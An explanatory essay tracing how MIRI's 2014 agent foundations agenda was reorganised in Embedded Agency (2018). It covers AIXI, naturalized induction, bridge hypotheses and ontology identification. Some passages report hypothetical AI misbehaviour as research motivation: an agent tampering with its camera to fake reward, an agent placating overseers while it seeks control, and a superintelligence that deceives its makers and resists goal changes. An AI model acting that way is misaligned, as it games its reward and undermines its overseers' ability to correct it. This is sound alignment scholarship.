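# From MIRI's 2014 Agent Foundations Agenda to Embedded Agency (2018): What Was Kept, Merged, Dropped and Added

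## The two texts and the ideas they share

Agent foundations is a branch of AI safety research that looks for a mathematical account of what it takes for a machine to reason well, choose well and keep to the goals its makers gave it. Much of it comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the organisation with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, and its first aim was to speed up the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. According to MIRI's own history, Yudkowsky realised within about three years that aligning such a system with human values would be a separate problem, and most of the research shifted to alignment. The organisation took its present name in 2013, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* entry.

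Researchers at MIRI have twice set out the open problems of this field at length. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, by Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein (December 2014), sorted the problems under three headings: highly reliable agent designs, error tolerance and value specification. *Embedded Agency*, by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant (late 2018), presented a single subject with four subproblems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment.

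The relation between the two texts is unclear partly because of how Demski and Garrabrant described it. The article version, *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019), calls its research directions "largely a refactoring" of the 2014 problems, using a programmer's term for reorganising code without changing what it does. Garrabrant had already written, in a comment under *Embedded Agents*, the opening post of the 2018 series, that "it is mostly all the same problems". Taken literally, these remarks mean that the second text only reorganises the first. Yet the three old headings are gone, and subsystem alignment has no counterpart among them. Demski and Garrabrant also wrote that they were now treating the problems as an intellectual puzzle and not as a strategy for making AI safe. Their remarks alone don't establish whether the 2014 agenda has been superseded or has only become less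 popular.

### Agents, utilities and priors

In this literature, an agent is any system that takes in observations and outputs actions. A thermostat would qualify, but researchers are interested in agents that learn and plan. A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent should bring about. Since an agent rarely knows what an action will lead to, the standard rule is to take the action with the highest expected utility. An action's expected utility is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of that outcome given the action.

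Soares and Fallenstein observed that this rule looks complete but doesn't specify which possible worlds the agent considers, how probable each one is, or how to score a given world. Most of the theory that both texts build on is an attempt to answer these questions once for all environments.

The probabilities come from a prior, which is the weight an agent gives each hypothesis before it has seen any evidence. When evidence *e* arrives, Bayes' law revises the weight of each hypothesis *h*:

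$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

Suppose a machine prints ones and zeros, and an agent considers two hypotheses: the machine always prints 1 (prior 1/4), or it prints at random like a fair coin (prior 3/4). The machine then prints three ones, which has probability 1 under the first hypothesis and 1/8 under the second, so the probability of the first rises from 25% to 8/11, about 73%. A single zero would then reduce it to 0 permanently, because Bayes' law updates probabilities by multiplying them. For the same reason, a hypothesis left out of the prior can never gain weight later. Theorists therefore like to assume realizability, meaning that the true environment has some weight in the prior.

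### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a prior meant to cover everything a computer could compute. The agent sees one bit at a time and must predict the next. Its hypotheses are all the programs for a universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Each program's weight is the probability of generating it by coin flips, which is 2<sup>−ℓ</sup> for a program of ℓ bits, so a 10-bit program starts with about a thousand times the weight of a 20-bit one. Shorter programs represent simpler explanations, so the prior favours simplicity. The agent then predicts using Bayes' law. It discards programs whose output contradicts the bits seen so far and combines the remaining programs' predictions for the next bit in proportion to their weights.

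The scheme's guarantee is easy to derive. A Bayesian mixture always assigns a sequence of evidence at least the weight of *h* times the probability that *h* assigns it. If *h* has weight 2<sup>−ℓ</sup>, the mixture's log score (the logarithm of the probability it assigned to what happened) can never fall more than ℓ bits behind that of *h*, however long the sequence runs. Demski and Garrabrant stressed that this bound holds even when no hypothesis is true. Without realizability, nearly every other guarantee fails. The posterior may swing back and forth forever, and the agent's estimates of averages or hidden quantities may be arbitrarily bad.

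*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth, 2022) sets out two standing complaints about the Solomonoff prior: its weights depend on the choice of universal machine, and no program can compute them. Defenders answer the first by pointing out that priors built on different machines converge as data accumulate.

Solomonoff's agent only watches. In 2000 Marcus Hutter let it act, and named the result AIXI. Agent and environment take turns: in cycle *k* the agent sends out an action *a<sub>k</sub>*, and the environment sends back an observation *o<sub>k</sub>* and a reward *r<sub>k</sub>*, a number. This goes on until a last cycle *m*. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, wrote the agent's rule for choosing in one line, which Demski and Garrabrant later reproduced:

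$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,a_1 \ldots a_m) = o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right.

- *q* is a program, standing for one way the environment might work, and ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. The term 2<sup>−ℓ(*q*)</sup> is Solomonoff's weight for it.
- *U* is the universal machine. The condition under the last sum picks out the programs that, given the whole series of actions, produce exactly this series of observations and rewards. Since the series includes the past, a program that got the past wrong contributes nothing, and this is all the learning AIXI does.
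- The square bracket holds the total reward from now to the end.
- The alternating max and Σ signs are the planning. Each Σ averages over what the environment might send back. Each max assumes that the agent will choose as well as it can once it has seen the reply. The order follows the order of events, as in a chess program that looks ahead move by move.
- The arg max at the front returns the action, where a plain max would return its value.

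Suppose AIXI has one cycle left, can go left or right, and has two programs that fit its history. One is 3 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for left and 0 for right. The other is 5 bits long and gives a reward of 2 for right and 0 for left. Left scores 1 × 2<sup>−3</sup> = 0.125 and right scores 2 × 2<sup>−5</sup> = 0.0625, so AIXI goes left because the shorter program's greater weight outweighs the longer program's larger reward. If the history had ruled out the 3-bit program, AIXI would go right.

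Nobody can run AIXI as it stands. Hutter called it limit-computable, meaning that a program can make a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action, but can never indicate that it has settled. AIXI is useful as a standard, and *From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses it as the upper bound on a measure of intelligence that averages an agent's reward over all computable environments, giving more weight to simpler ones.

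### Agents outside the world and agents inside it

The formula assumes that the agent and its environment are separate and interact only through actions, which pass from agent to environment, and observations and rewards, which pass back. Demski and Garrabrant illustrated this separation with Alexei, who is playing a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and can hold in his head every game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. They called agents of this kind dualistic; other authors call them Cartesian, after Descartes's separation of mind from body.

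The second character in "Embedded Agency", Emmy, lives inside the world she is trying to change. Unlike someone playing a video game, she has no controller, because her choice is itself an event in that world. She is smaller than the world, so she cannot hold an accurate model of it in her head. She can study and alter herself, for better or worse. She is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and her parts can break or work against one another. An embedded agent is an agent in Emmy's position, as every robot, computer program and human being is.

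For AIXI the gap is more than a matter of scale, because its prior contains only computable environments and AIXI itself is not computable. No hypothesis it considers can therefore contain AIXI. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a 2025 paper on learning among several agents, describes what happens when two AIXI agents meet. Each is part of the other's environment, which makes that environment uncomputable, so neither agent's prior contains its true environment. Theorems that assume realizability then do not apply.

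For years the usual view was that an AIXI-like agent would fail if one simply dropped the division between agent and environment, but few people checked. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) tried the most direct repair, a variant that treats its own actions as part of the data that the universal prior must explain. They gave it the simplest environment they could think of, in which the reward repeats the agent's last action. For some sequences of actions, the variant never reliably learns even this. But an adversary has to pick those sequences, and Wyeth and Hutter could not say whether the agent's own choices would ever produce one. They also proved that the variant can learn any deterministic environment if the prior is rescaled so that its probabilities sum to one. The mismatch between the agent and its hypotheses is therefore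 still a strong argument against AIXI as a model of an embedded agent, but its practical consequences are less settled.

The idea of an embedded agent, and the word "embedded" itself, were in use before 2018. In 2012 Hutter described AIXI as "embedded" in an unknown environment, though he meant only that it interacts with one. In the same year Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring proposed models of agents inside the universe's computation. In the most extreme of these, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the environment's tape. Soares and Fallenstein wrote that a machine more intelligent than people would be "embedded within and computed by" the universe it learns about. They criticized Solomonoff's set-up for separating agent from environment, but nevertheless credited Hutter's with capturing a large part of the problem. They then asked what the equivalent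 would be for an agent that is a subprocess of the world it studies, which is the situation Demski and Garrabrant later gave Emmy. Demski and Garrabrant derived their whole list of subproblems from this idea, whereas Soares and Fallenstein had used it to state particular problems.

### Dates and versions

- December 2013 to March 2014: Rob Bensinger posts five essays on the forum LessWrong about naturalized induction, the problem of learning about a world that contains the learner. The first appears on 23 December. *Bridge Collapse*, by Bensinger (2014), follows on 18 February, and *The Problem with AIXI*, by Bensinger (2014), ends the series on 18 March.
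- 23 December 2014: MIRI releases the agenda under its first title, "Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests", with a short announcement, MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*.
- 2014 and 2015: six supporting papers come out, one for each research topic. MIRI's *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* page collects them, together with an annotated bibliography.
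- July 2016: MIRI announces the present title, to keep the agenda apart from a second one on machine learning systems.
- 2017: Springer prints the agenda as a chapter of *The Technological Singularity: Managing the Journey*.
- October and November 2018: Demski and Garrabrant post *Embedded Agency* in instalments. The index at GreaterWrong (2018), a mirror of LessWrong, gives 8 November for the afterword, "Embedded Curiosities".
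- February 2019: the article version goes up on the preprint server arXiv.
- August 2020: Demski and Garrabrant substantially update all versions.

Both texts exist in more than one version, and the wording changed between versions. In the passage MIRI quoted at the 2014 release, Soares and Fallenstein called it "necessary" to gain a solid theoretical understanding of why an agent deserves confidence. In the retitled version, which still carries the report number 2014–8, they call a solid formal understanding "important". The sentence about a complex universe appears in the retitled version and, even on the latest possible dating, is older than the 2018 posts.

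### Four tests of a substantive change

Two lists of problems can look different and ask for the same work, or look alike and ask for different work. A change between them is substantive if it meets at least one of these conditions:

1. A problem enters or leaves the list.
2. The conditions for solving a problem change.
3. The claimed links between problems change.
4. Researchers choose different work because of it.

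The first test compares problems rather than headings, so a problem can remain on the list even if its heading is gone. The second covers cases where a name stays the same but its meaning changes. For example, Solomonoff induction is a good answer to "what is the best way to predict?" if the predictor may be larger than the world, but it doesn't answer the question if the predictor has to fit inside the world. The links between problems can also change. Soares and Fallenstein held that formalising naturalized induction seems to require a theory of logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what follows from things one already knows. A later author who kept both problems but denied this dependence would be telling researchers to start somewhere else.

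The fourth test is the hardest to apply, because the evidence lies outside the two texts and a change in what people work on may have other causes. For example, MIRI, where Soares is now president (Gioino 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*), has moved its priority from research to warning the public and calling for a halt to AI development. MIRI says it did this because alignment is not on track to be solved in time, a reason unrelated to how *Embedded Agency* arranged the problems in 2018. A change that passes none of the four tests is presentational.

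## Naturalized induction from 2013 to 2018

Bensinger's essays, the 2014 agenda with its supporting paper, and "Embedded Agency" all deal with naturalized induction, or learning about a world that contains the learner. The idea of what a solution would be changed between 2013 and 2018.

The essays grew out of a Facebook discussion. According to a note under the first essay, Yudkowsky explained his thoughts on the problem in that discussion and answered questions for several hours, and Bensinger then turned the material into a series of posts.

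### Two explanations of the same colours

*Building Phenomenological Bridges* (Bensinger, 2013) begins with a toy reasoner named Cai, which receives colours in blocks of four and has to predict the next block. So far it has received CYYM, CYYY, CYCM and CYYY, where C is cyan, Y is yellow and M is magenta. Cai starts by assuming that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid of black, white and grey tiles, which change according to fixed local rules. It takes the four colours in a block to come from the tiles to its south, west, north and east, in that order.

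Cai needs two kinds of rule to make a prediction. Physical rules tell it how the tiles change, and a further rule translates the shades of tiles into the colours it receives. Bensinger called a rule of the second kind, when the agent holds it as a revisable belief, a bridge hypothesis. It connects an agent's data to the objects in the agent's model of the world. He gave two combinations of physics and bridge that fit Cai's data:

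- **Hypothesis A** has a simple bridge: black tiles look cyan, white tiles look yellow and grey tiles look magenta. Its physics is complicated. Neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, except that a white tile between a white one and a grey one turns black. A black tile between two white ones turns white, unless it touches a third white tile.
- **Hypothesis B** has simple physics: neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades, and nothing else changes. Its bridge has an exception, because a grey tile to the north looks cyan instead of magenta.

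The table shows both sets of rules applied forward. Each grid shows the top row and then the middle row, with W for white, G for grey and B for black. The bottom row is black throughout. A grey tile with two white neighbours swaps with both, so it turns white and they turn grey.

| Block | Colours | Grid under A | Grid under B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | CYYM | WWW / WBG | WWW / WBG |
| 2 | CYYY | WWG / WBW | WWG / WBW |
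| 3 | CYCM | WBW / WBG | WGW / WBG |
| 4 | CYYY | WWG / WBW | GWG / WBW |
| 5, predicted | A: CYCM; B: CMCM | WBW / WBG | WGW / GBG |

Cai receives cyan from the north in block 3. The northern tile has turned black under A, while under B it is grey but looks cyan. Both hypotheses fit all sixteen colours received so far. Their predictions first differ on the second colour of block 5, which is yellow under A and magenta under B.

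Until that colour arrives, Cai can only choose between them by weighing the complexity of the physics against that of the bridge. Bensinger argued that an agent has to count both. If Cai ignored the complexity of bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with a separate rule linking each of the apricot's atoms to some complex experience. If it accepted only the simplest bridges, it would conclude that the world consists of objects shaped like its own sensations.

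Bensinger objected to having an agent's designers avoid the problem by fixing the bridge in advance, because they don't know for certain how the agent's perceptions arise from physics, and the agent's hardware may change. He also pointed out that Cai is too complicated to be a single tile. Its computations must run on something, so it eventually needs bridges to its own hardware as well as to its surroundings.

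### The anvil

In Bensinger's terms, AIXI has a bridge axiom where it needs a bridge hypothesis. It treats the output of each program in its prior as a prediction of its own observations and rewards, and no evidence can change that rule.

Bensinger's main example of the harm is an agent that drops an anvil on its own computer. Suppose someone could run AIXI on a physical machine with a camera and a robot arm. At first Bensinger argued that AIXI cannot represent its own destruction at all, because its programs never stop producing output. Whether that is true depends on the formulation of AIXI. Wyeth and Hutter use a version in which the probabilities of the next symbols may add up to less than one, to allow for the chance that the interaction ends.

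Bensinger had a second argument, which applies even if some programs can halt:

1. Let *p* be a program that reproduces everything AIXI has observed and continues to produce output after the anvil lands.
2. Let *q* be the same program with an added instruction to halt at the impact. If the instruction takes 20 bits, the prior weight of *q* is 2<sup>−20</sup> times that of *p*, or about a millionth.
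3. Both programs fit every observation before the impact equally well, so Bayes' law never changes this ratio.
4. If *q* is right, no observations follow the impact, and AIXI cannot learn from its mistake.

As AIXI approaches the anvil, it therefore favors the program that predicts continued observations over the other program by a million to one. A person can expect to die because she has seen other people die and knows that she is like them. AIXI can't make this inference because no program in its prior is a model of AIXI.

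Bensinger wrote the essay as a dialogue with Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Xia proposes training AIXI by having a programmer lower its reward whenever it moves towards something dangerous. Bensinger replies that AIXI would learn to predict the programmer rather than the danger. It would expect no punishment for approaching hazards the programmer fails to recognise, or for approaching any hazard while the programmer is out of the room.

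### The reply that AIXI finds its own bridge

Readers objected from the first essay onwards. One commenter under *Building Phenomenological Bridges* imagined AIXI running on a laptop. It would come across the laptop, flip a bit in it, notice that its visual field had turned blue, and eventually work out that the laptop was itself. Another commenter put the idea in symbols. Let *S*(*t*) be the state of the universe at time *t*, and suppose some program can compute it. A short program for predicting AIXI's observations could then consist of *S* and a function *f* that finds the machine inside the universe and reads off its input:

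$$o_t = f(S(t))$$

The function *f* is a bridge. Nobody has to build it into AIXI, because the search for short predictive programs will turn it up.

This reply successfully answers the claim that AIXI has no flexible bridges. The length of such a program is roughly the length of *S* plus the length of *f*, so AIXI's preference for short programs already weighs complicated physics against complicated bridges, as Cai had to. The reply also weakens the anvil argument. A program that reads a physical memory chip may stop or produce garbage once the chip is gone, without any extra instruction, so a program that continues to describe the laboratory might be the longer one. Bensinger compared two programs that differ only in a halting instruction, but AIXI would compare many others too. A commenter, Cyan, asked him why he was so sure that the mistaken view of the world had the shorter program,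 and he never proved that it does. In the same discussion, Bensinger acknowledged that his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI could start without a conception of death and later arrive at one.

The reply gives AIXI only a partial model of itself. Because *S* has to be computable, it can describe the laptop's case, camera and wiring but not the computation that makes the laptop AIXI. AIXI's actions enter the program from outside, and AIXI always predicts that it will choose them by updating correctly on its memories. It can learn that breaking the camera will blind it, but it has no hypothesis in which damage to the processor changes how it chooses. The commenter who proposed *f* also saw that once the anvil destroys the machine, *f*(*S*(*t*)) has no value, so AIXI has to fall back on some other model, with unpredictable results.

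Part of the anvil problem is learning in a world where some mistakes are permanent, which V_V, a commenter under Bensinger's second essay, separated from the problem of modelling oneself. Researchers in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by reward, usually avoid the learning problem by assuming that an agent can recover from any mistake. V_V doubted that it has a general solution, since a learner needs either some prior knowledge of its surroundings or supervision. Cyan gave their own children as a similar example, who would have been maimed or killed without parents to watch them.

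Some readers thought an agent could do without bridges entirely. cousin_it, commenting on the first essay, described an agent that knows its own source code and has a prior over programs for the whole world. It tries to prove statements of the form "if my program responds to inputs in this way, the world turns out that way". The agent locates itself wherever the world's behaviour provably depends on its program, without being told what a transistor is. But its goals then have to refer to the basic level of reality. cousin_it called this a big problem, because people know how paperclips look but not how they are represented at that level.

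Bensinger, in *Naturalized Induction*, a wiki entry, later divided the problem into five parts:

- finding the limits of agents modelled on AIXI;
- choosing a format for hypotheses;
- deciding how exotic a world the agent should be able to consider;
- finding reasonable priors for bridge hypotheses;
- working out what a reasoner should infer from the fact that it exists, a subject known as anthropics.

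### Soares asks for a score

Soares and Fallenstein listed naturalized induction and ontology identification as the two technical problems under realistic world-models. They referred readers to the same supporting paper for both. MIRI released that paper on 22 January 2015 and announced it in *New report* (2015).

Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, did not use the vocabulary of bridges. He wanted an exact statement of the problem before anyone tried to solve it, and he took Solomonoff's theory of prediction as his pattern. A statement of this kind must settle what the expected-utility rule leaves open: the environments, their weights and the score. In Solomonoff's case the score is

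$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \big[M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t)\big]$$

where *M* is an environment, *M<sub>t</sub>* is the bit it outputs at time *t*, and *A<sub>t</sub>* is the probability that agent *A* gave to that bit being 1. With logarithms to base 2, an agent that gave probability 0.9 to a bit that turns out to be 1 scores −0.15 for it. An agent that gave it 0.5 scores −1, and one that gave it 0.1 scores −3.3. The overall score adds these results over all environments, each weighted by its simplicity:

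$$SI(A) = \sum_M 2^{-\langle M \rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

Here ⟨*M*⟩ is the length of *M* in bits. Solomonoff induction is the ideal way to get a high score. Soares asked what would replace Solomonoff induction for an agent that is part of *M*.

The set of environments is already hard to define. Solomonoff could use every Turing machine, but almost none of them contain a given agent. The natural replacement is the set of machines that embed the agent's algorithm, but nobody has a satisfactory definition of "embed". The set also has to include the real world. Physics looks computable today, but scientists once thought it was Newtonian, and Soares did not want a definition of good reasoning to depend on current theories. The simplicity prior is also hard to define, because nobody yet knows how to count the bits in a "possible reality" as one can in a Turing machine.

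Soares also showed why making Solomonoff's predictor smaller doesn't help. A smaller version might consider only programs shorter than *l* bits that run for at most *t* steps per turn. Running all of these takes the predictor itself more than *t* steps per turn. Any world that contains the predictor must therefore run for more than *t* steps per turn, so the predictor gives probability zero to every world in which it exists. An embedded agent has to reason about worlds it cannot compute, and Soares concluded that it would need a theory of logical uncertainty.

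Scoring raises questions that did not arise for Solomonoff, such as whether an agent should gain points for building a new sensor or for altering its surroundings so that they become easier to predict. Soares used a game called Heating Up to show how far the usual framework falls short. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X takes all ten, but working out how to perform X requires a very large amount of computation, and the box destroys its prizes if a thermometer detects too much heat from the agent.

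Two agents could both output X, but one that used a long computation would get nothing, while one that used a clever shortcut would get ten prizes. In Hutter's framework the environment responds only to actions, so it has to treat both agents alike. To score them correctly, one must find each agent within the physical world and decide what it could have done, which requires a theory of counterfactuals.

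### Observations, outcomes and diamonds

Soares thought that Hutter's framework would score the wrong thing even if the boundary between agent and environment were clear, because it adds up the rewards in the agent's observations. He imagined an agent that receives a video stream and gets a reward whenever smiling faces appear on it. An agent with a high score would probably put a photograph of smiling faces in front of the camera and keep it there, since the score depends only on the video and showing a photograph is easier than making people happy.

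Punishing the agent for tampering wouldn't solve this. As long as people control the reward according to the agent's best hypotheses, it does well to placate them while it looks for a way to take control. Better sensors help only if achieving the real goal remains the easiest way to trigger them, and Soares thought that nobody could guarantee this. He cited a 2002 case in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used an evolutionary search to design an oscillating circuit. The search found a circuit that used the tracks on its board as a radio and amplified signals from nearby computers.

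Soares concluded that a score must depend on what happens in the world, not on what the agent observes. A commenter under Bensinger's last essay had suggested giving the agent a utility function over its world-model instead of its sensory channel, but had noted that someone would still have to define the function. Soares and Fallenstein used diamond as an example to show why defining it is difficult.

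Ontology identification is the problem of finding the things a goal refers to inside a model of the world. An ontology, in this sense, is the set of basic objects that a model or goal uses. Suppose an agent's only goal is to make diamond. Soares's version of the score counts the carbon atoms bonded to four other carbon atoms and adds up the count over time. The history of the world comes as a Turing machine together with a record of actions and observations, so computing the score requires finding the atoms in the machine. If the machine simulates atomic physics, some part of its data probably corresponds to them. In a simulation of quantum mechanics, however, atoms are only approximate patterns with many borderline cases, and the person who wrote the goal may not have known about quantum mechanics.

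Peter de Blanc had examined this subject in "Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems", a 2011 report for MIRI, which then had a different name. Soares described the report as a preliminary examination, and Soares and Fallenstein cited it to support the more specific point that an agent needs an explicit mechanism for dealing with changes in its ontology. An ontological crisis differs slightly from the situation Soares described. Soares's scorer has a finished model and a goal, and must match them. An agent in an ontological crisis already has a goal that works in its current model, and then adopts a better model in which the objects of the goal are missing. A general method of matching would help with both, but the agent in a crisis also has to decide what its goal now means.

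### What happened to the problem in 2018

Naturalized induction is the sixth of seven problems that Demski and Garrabrant listed under embedded world-models, and they gave it four short paragraphs. It is less prominent than in the 2014 agenda, partly because they divided up what Soares had included in it. They split the problem of the agent being smaller than its world into realizability and logical uncertainty, moved the question of what an agent could have done to decision theory, and gave anthropics, which Soares had mentioned in passing, its own entry. Naturalized induction now covers only the task of learning models that include oneself.

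Demski and Garrabrant returned to bridge hypotheses in this narrower setting. They described an agent that separately represents what it knows about itself by introspection, what the universe might be like, and a hypothesis that connects the two. They then asked "whether this is the right structure at all", since babies do not seem to learn this way. They also borrowed the philosopher Thomas Nagel's objection that every hypothesis of this kind describes the world as if from outside, which is strange for someone inside it. Neither remark refutes Bensinger's proposal, since a good design for a machine need not resemble a baby. But Bensinger had treated this structure as necessary, while Demski and Garrabrant left it as one option among others, none of which they or anyone else has described.

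The demand for a way to score agents almost disappeared. Soares and Fallenstein had included "How is the agent scored?" in their statement of the problem, but Demski and Garrabrant asked instead for a theory of rational belief that would support an embedded agent as firmly as Bayesian theory supports one outside its world. Objections to Orseau and Ring's 2012 model, which places an agent inside the universe's computation and defines a score, help explain the change. Soares objected that the definition requires someone to supply a probability distribution that already captures our beliefs about the environment, and so leaves out the hard part. Demski and Garrabrant objected that the model relies on an extremely intelligent designer who stands outside reality and picks an agent to put into it, which no embedded agent can do.

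Demski and Garrabrant's objection also applies to Soares's project. A score over all environments that contain an agent helps a designer compare agents from outside, but it doesn't tell the agent how to form beliefs. The formula Soares wanted could therefore be found without providing what Demski and Garrabrant asked for. For naturalized induction, at least, the conditions for a solution changed along with the arrangement of the problems. The difference is limited, though, because Soares, like Demski and Garrabrant, wanted understanding rather than a program to run. He expected his score to be uncomputable and valued it for the concepts it would produce, just as Solomonoff's work had produced the simplicity prior.

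Ontology identification reappears in "Embedded Agency" as ontological crises, a name taken from the title of de Blanc's paper. The new entry covers an agent that discovers its model, or even its goal, uses a different ontology from the real world. Demski and Garrabrant replaced the diamond example with the observation that everything people value seems to exist only in high-level models, which describe things like tables and chairs rather than quarks. Because human values do not refer to the lowest level, people can keep them when their theory of physics changes. This suggests that, instead of searching each new physical theory for atoms, an agent could keep its goals in a high-level model and revise only the connection between that model and the physics underneath. Nobody has yet worked out how to revise that connection, so the original problem is still unsolved.

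That connection is the subject of multi-level world-models, which the 2014 agenda had placed under value specification as a way to help an agent identify what its makers want. Demski and Garrabrant derived the same problem from the agent's size. An agent that can't hold the whole world in detail has to use rough models most of the time and switch to finer ones when it needs them. Standard probability theory gives little guidance on when to switch, or on how to translate between levels that don't line up. When two levels contradict each other, the agent also has to decide whether the high-level model is only approximate or one of the models is wrong. An agent with no human values to learn would still face these difficulties, so moving the problem out of value specification also changed the reason for working on it.

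### Formal work since then

In their 2025 paper, Wyeth and Hutter also reviewed other attempts to put AIXI inside its environment. They thought highly of reflective AIXI, an agent that MIRI researchers had proposed in 2015. Its hypotheses include machines that can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about such machines and randomises its answer wherever a definite one would lead to a contradiction. Reflective AIXI is no harder to compute than the environments it considers, so its prior can contain environments that include agents like itself. Later work showed that a program can approximate one such oracle with guesses that eventually settle. For an idealised agent, these results answer much of what Soares asked about which environments to consider and how to weight them. They don't define what it means for a physical world to embed an algorithm, since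 the agent still exchanges separate actions and observations with its environment. The question of scoring also remains open, because these agents still maximise a reward that they observe, and a photograph in front of the camera would satisfy them. Reflective AIXI also couldn't play Heating Up, since it has unlimited computing power and its thinking uses no resources. Wyeth and Hutter regard this unlimited computing power as its one serious weakness, and they do not know how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

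## The 2014 agenda: three headings and fifteen problems

Naturalized induction and ontology identification are two of the fifteen problems in the 2014 agenda. One argument about machines more intelligent than people motivates all fifteen. Even without a human motive such as lust for power, such a machine would have an incentive to take resources that people are using, because more resources help with nearly any goal. It would also have an incentive to deceive its makers and to resist changes to its goals, because a machine with new goals would stop working towards the old ones.

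From this Soares and Fallenstein derived three challenges, which became the agenda's headings:

- Highly reliable agent designs: how to build an agent that pursues the goals it has, even in situations its programmers never imagined.
- Error tolerance: how to build an agent that helps its programmers correct it, since the early versions are bound to contain mistakes.
- Value specification: how to give the agent goals that are good for people.

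Meeting one challenge doesn't make up for failing another. A reliable agent whose goal is to cure cancer might steal resources and kidnap test subjects if nobody has specified what else people want. An agent clever enough to work out what its makers intended might still not act on it, just as people understand that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction and use contraceptives anyway.

### Why testing is not enough

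Soares and Fallenstein held that even extensive testing could not justify trust in such a system. They gave the example of Bird and Layzell's evolved oscillator, which used its circuit board as a radio. In a 2015 essay on its research methods, MIRI added that if Bird and Layzell had tested their search on a virtual board that simulated only the features they considered relevant, the tests would have revealed nothing wrong, because radio reception would not have been among those features.

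People therefore also need a formal understanding of why the system should behave well. Soares and Fallenstein divided this into an exact description of the problem the system has to solve and an explanation of why that particular system will solve it. The explanation has to wait until there is a design, but work on the description can begin earlier, and most of the agenda is an attempt to begin it. Because so little was known about future designs, they looked for basic concepts that would be useful for any design.

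MIRI drew a comparison with probability theory. Without it, researchers could probably still have got far with neural networks, but they would not have known to check whether a system gives some hypotheses a prior of zero, which means it can never learn them. Researchers at MIRI believed that similarly large pieces of theory were still missing.

### Poe, Shannon and the chess analogy

Soares and Fallenstein's main example of useful theory comes from computer chess. In the 1830s Johann Maelzel was exhibiting the Mechanical Turk, an automaton that appeared to play chess. In *Maelzel's Chess-Player* (1836), Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a person was hiding inside, but one of his arguments would rule out every possible chess machine. He compared the Turk with Charles Babbage's calculating machine, whose gears can carry out a calculation because each step follows necessarily from the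 one before. Poe argued that no chess move follows necessarily from the last, and that even if the machine's own moves did, the opponent's free choices would interrupt them.

Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Telephone Laboratories, showed how a machine can deal with an opponent it cannot predict. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a procedure that builds a tree of possible games by listing every move, every reply to each move, and so on until each line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. The machine then works backwards from the ends, assuming that each side always chooses what is best for it. In a small example, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. Black's best replies leave White with scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move worth +1. White doesn't need to know in advance what Black will do, so Poe's argument fails.

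No computer could finish this calculation for a whole game. A typical position has about 30 legal moves, so one move and one reply give roughly 1,000 possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives 10<sup>120</sup>. Shannon calculated that a machine examining one line of play per microsecond would need more than 10<sup>90</sup> years to choose its first move. He therefore turned to programs that look a few moves ahead and then estimate how good the position is, for example by counting pieces. These estimates approximate the result of searching the full tree. Soares and Fallenstein wanted a similar ideal for general intelligence, a solution that nobody could run but that people could use to judge practical designs.

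The history of computer chess only partly supports Soares and Fallenstein. In 1914 Leonardo Torres y Quevedo built a machine that played king and rook against a lone king and forced checkmate however its human opponent moved. It followed explicit rules and needed no game tree, so Poe's argument had a working counterexample 36 years before Shannon's paper. The machine could play only one simple endgame, though. Alan Turing designed a chess program in 1947 and tested it with pencil and paper, according to the Computer History Museum's *Early Theorists*. Shannon credited John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's 1944 work on game theory with the result that every chess position is either a forced win for one side or a draw. This supports Soares and Fallenstein, since the mathematics came before the programs.

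Shannon criticized a different argument in Poe's essay, which appeared in the Southern Literary Messenger. Poe reasoned that the Turk could not be a machine because it sometimes lost. He thought that once an inventor had found the principle for winning one game, making the machine win every game would be no harder. Shannon called this a non sequitur. Yet Poe's claim is nearly true of a search through the full game tree, because the same procedure plays every game perfectly. Poe had ignored how much computation this takes, which an ideal solution also leaves out. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, 47 years after Shannon's paper, and programmers needed several more basic ideas to get there, according to *Unbounded analysis*, an essay defending MIRI's method.

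The permitted moves and the goal of chess are also "sharply defined", which was one reason Shannon chose it. Soares and Fallenstein had no such definition of the problem facing an agent inside its world, so they would have to supply one. MIRI's essay offers closer precedents. Andrey Kolmogorov formalized probability after centuries of paradoxes, and Turing and Alonzo Church developed a theory of computation before modern computers existed. These cases show that people can turn a vague notion into a theory well before they need it. But MIRI listed only successes, so its examples are poor evidence of how often such attempts succeed.

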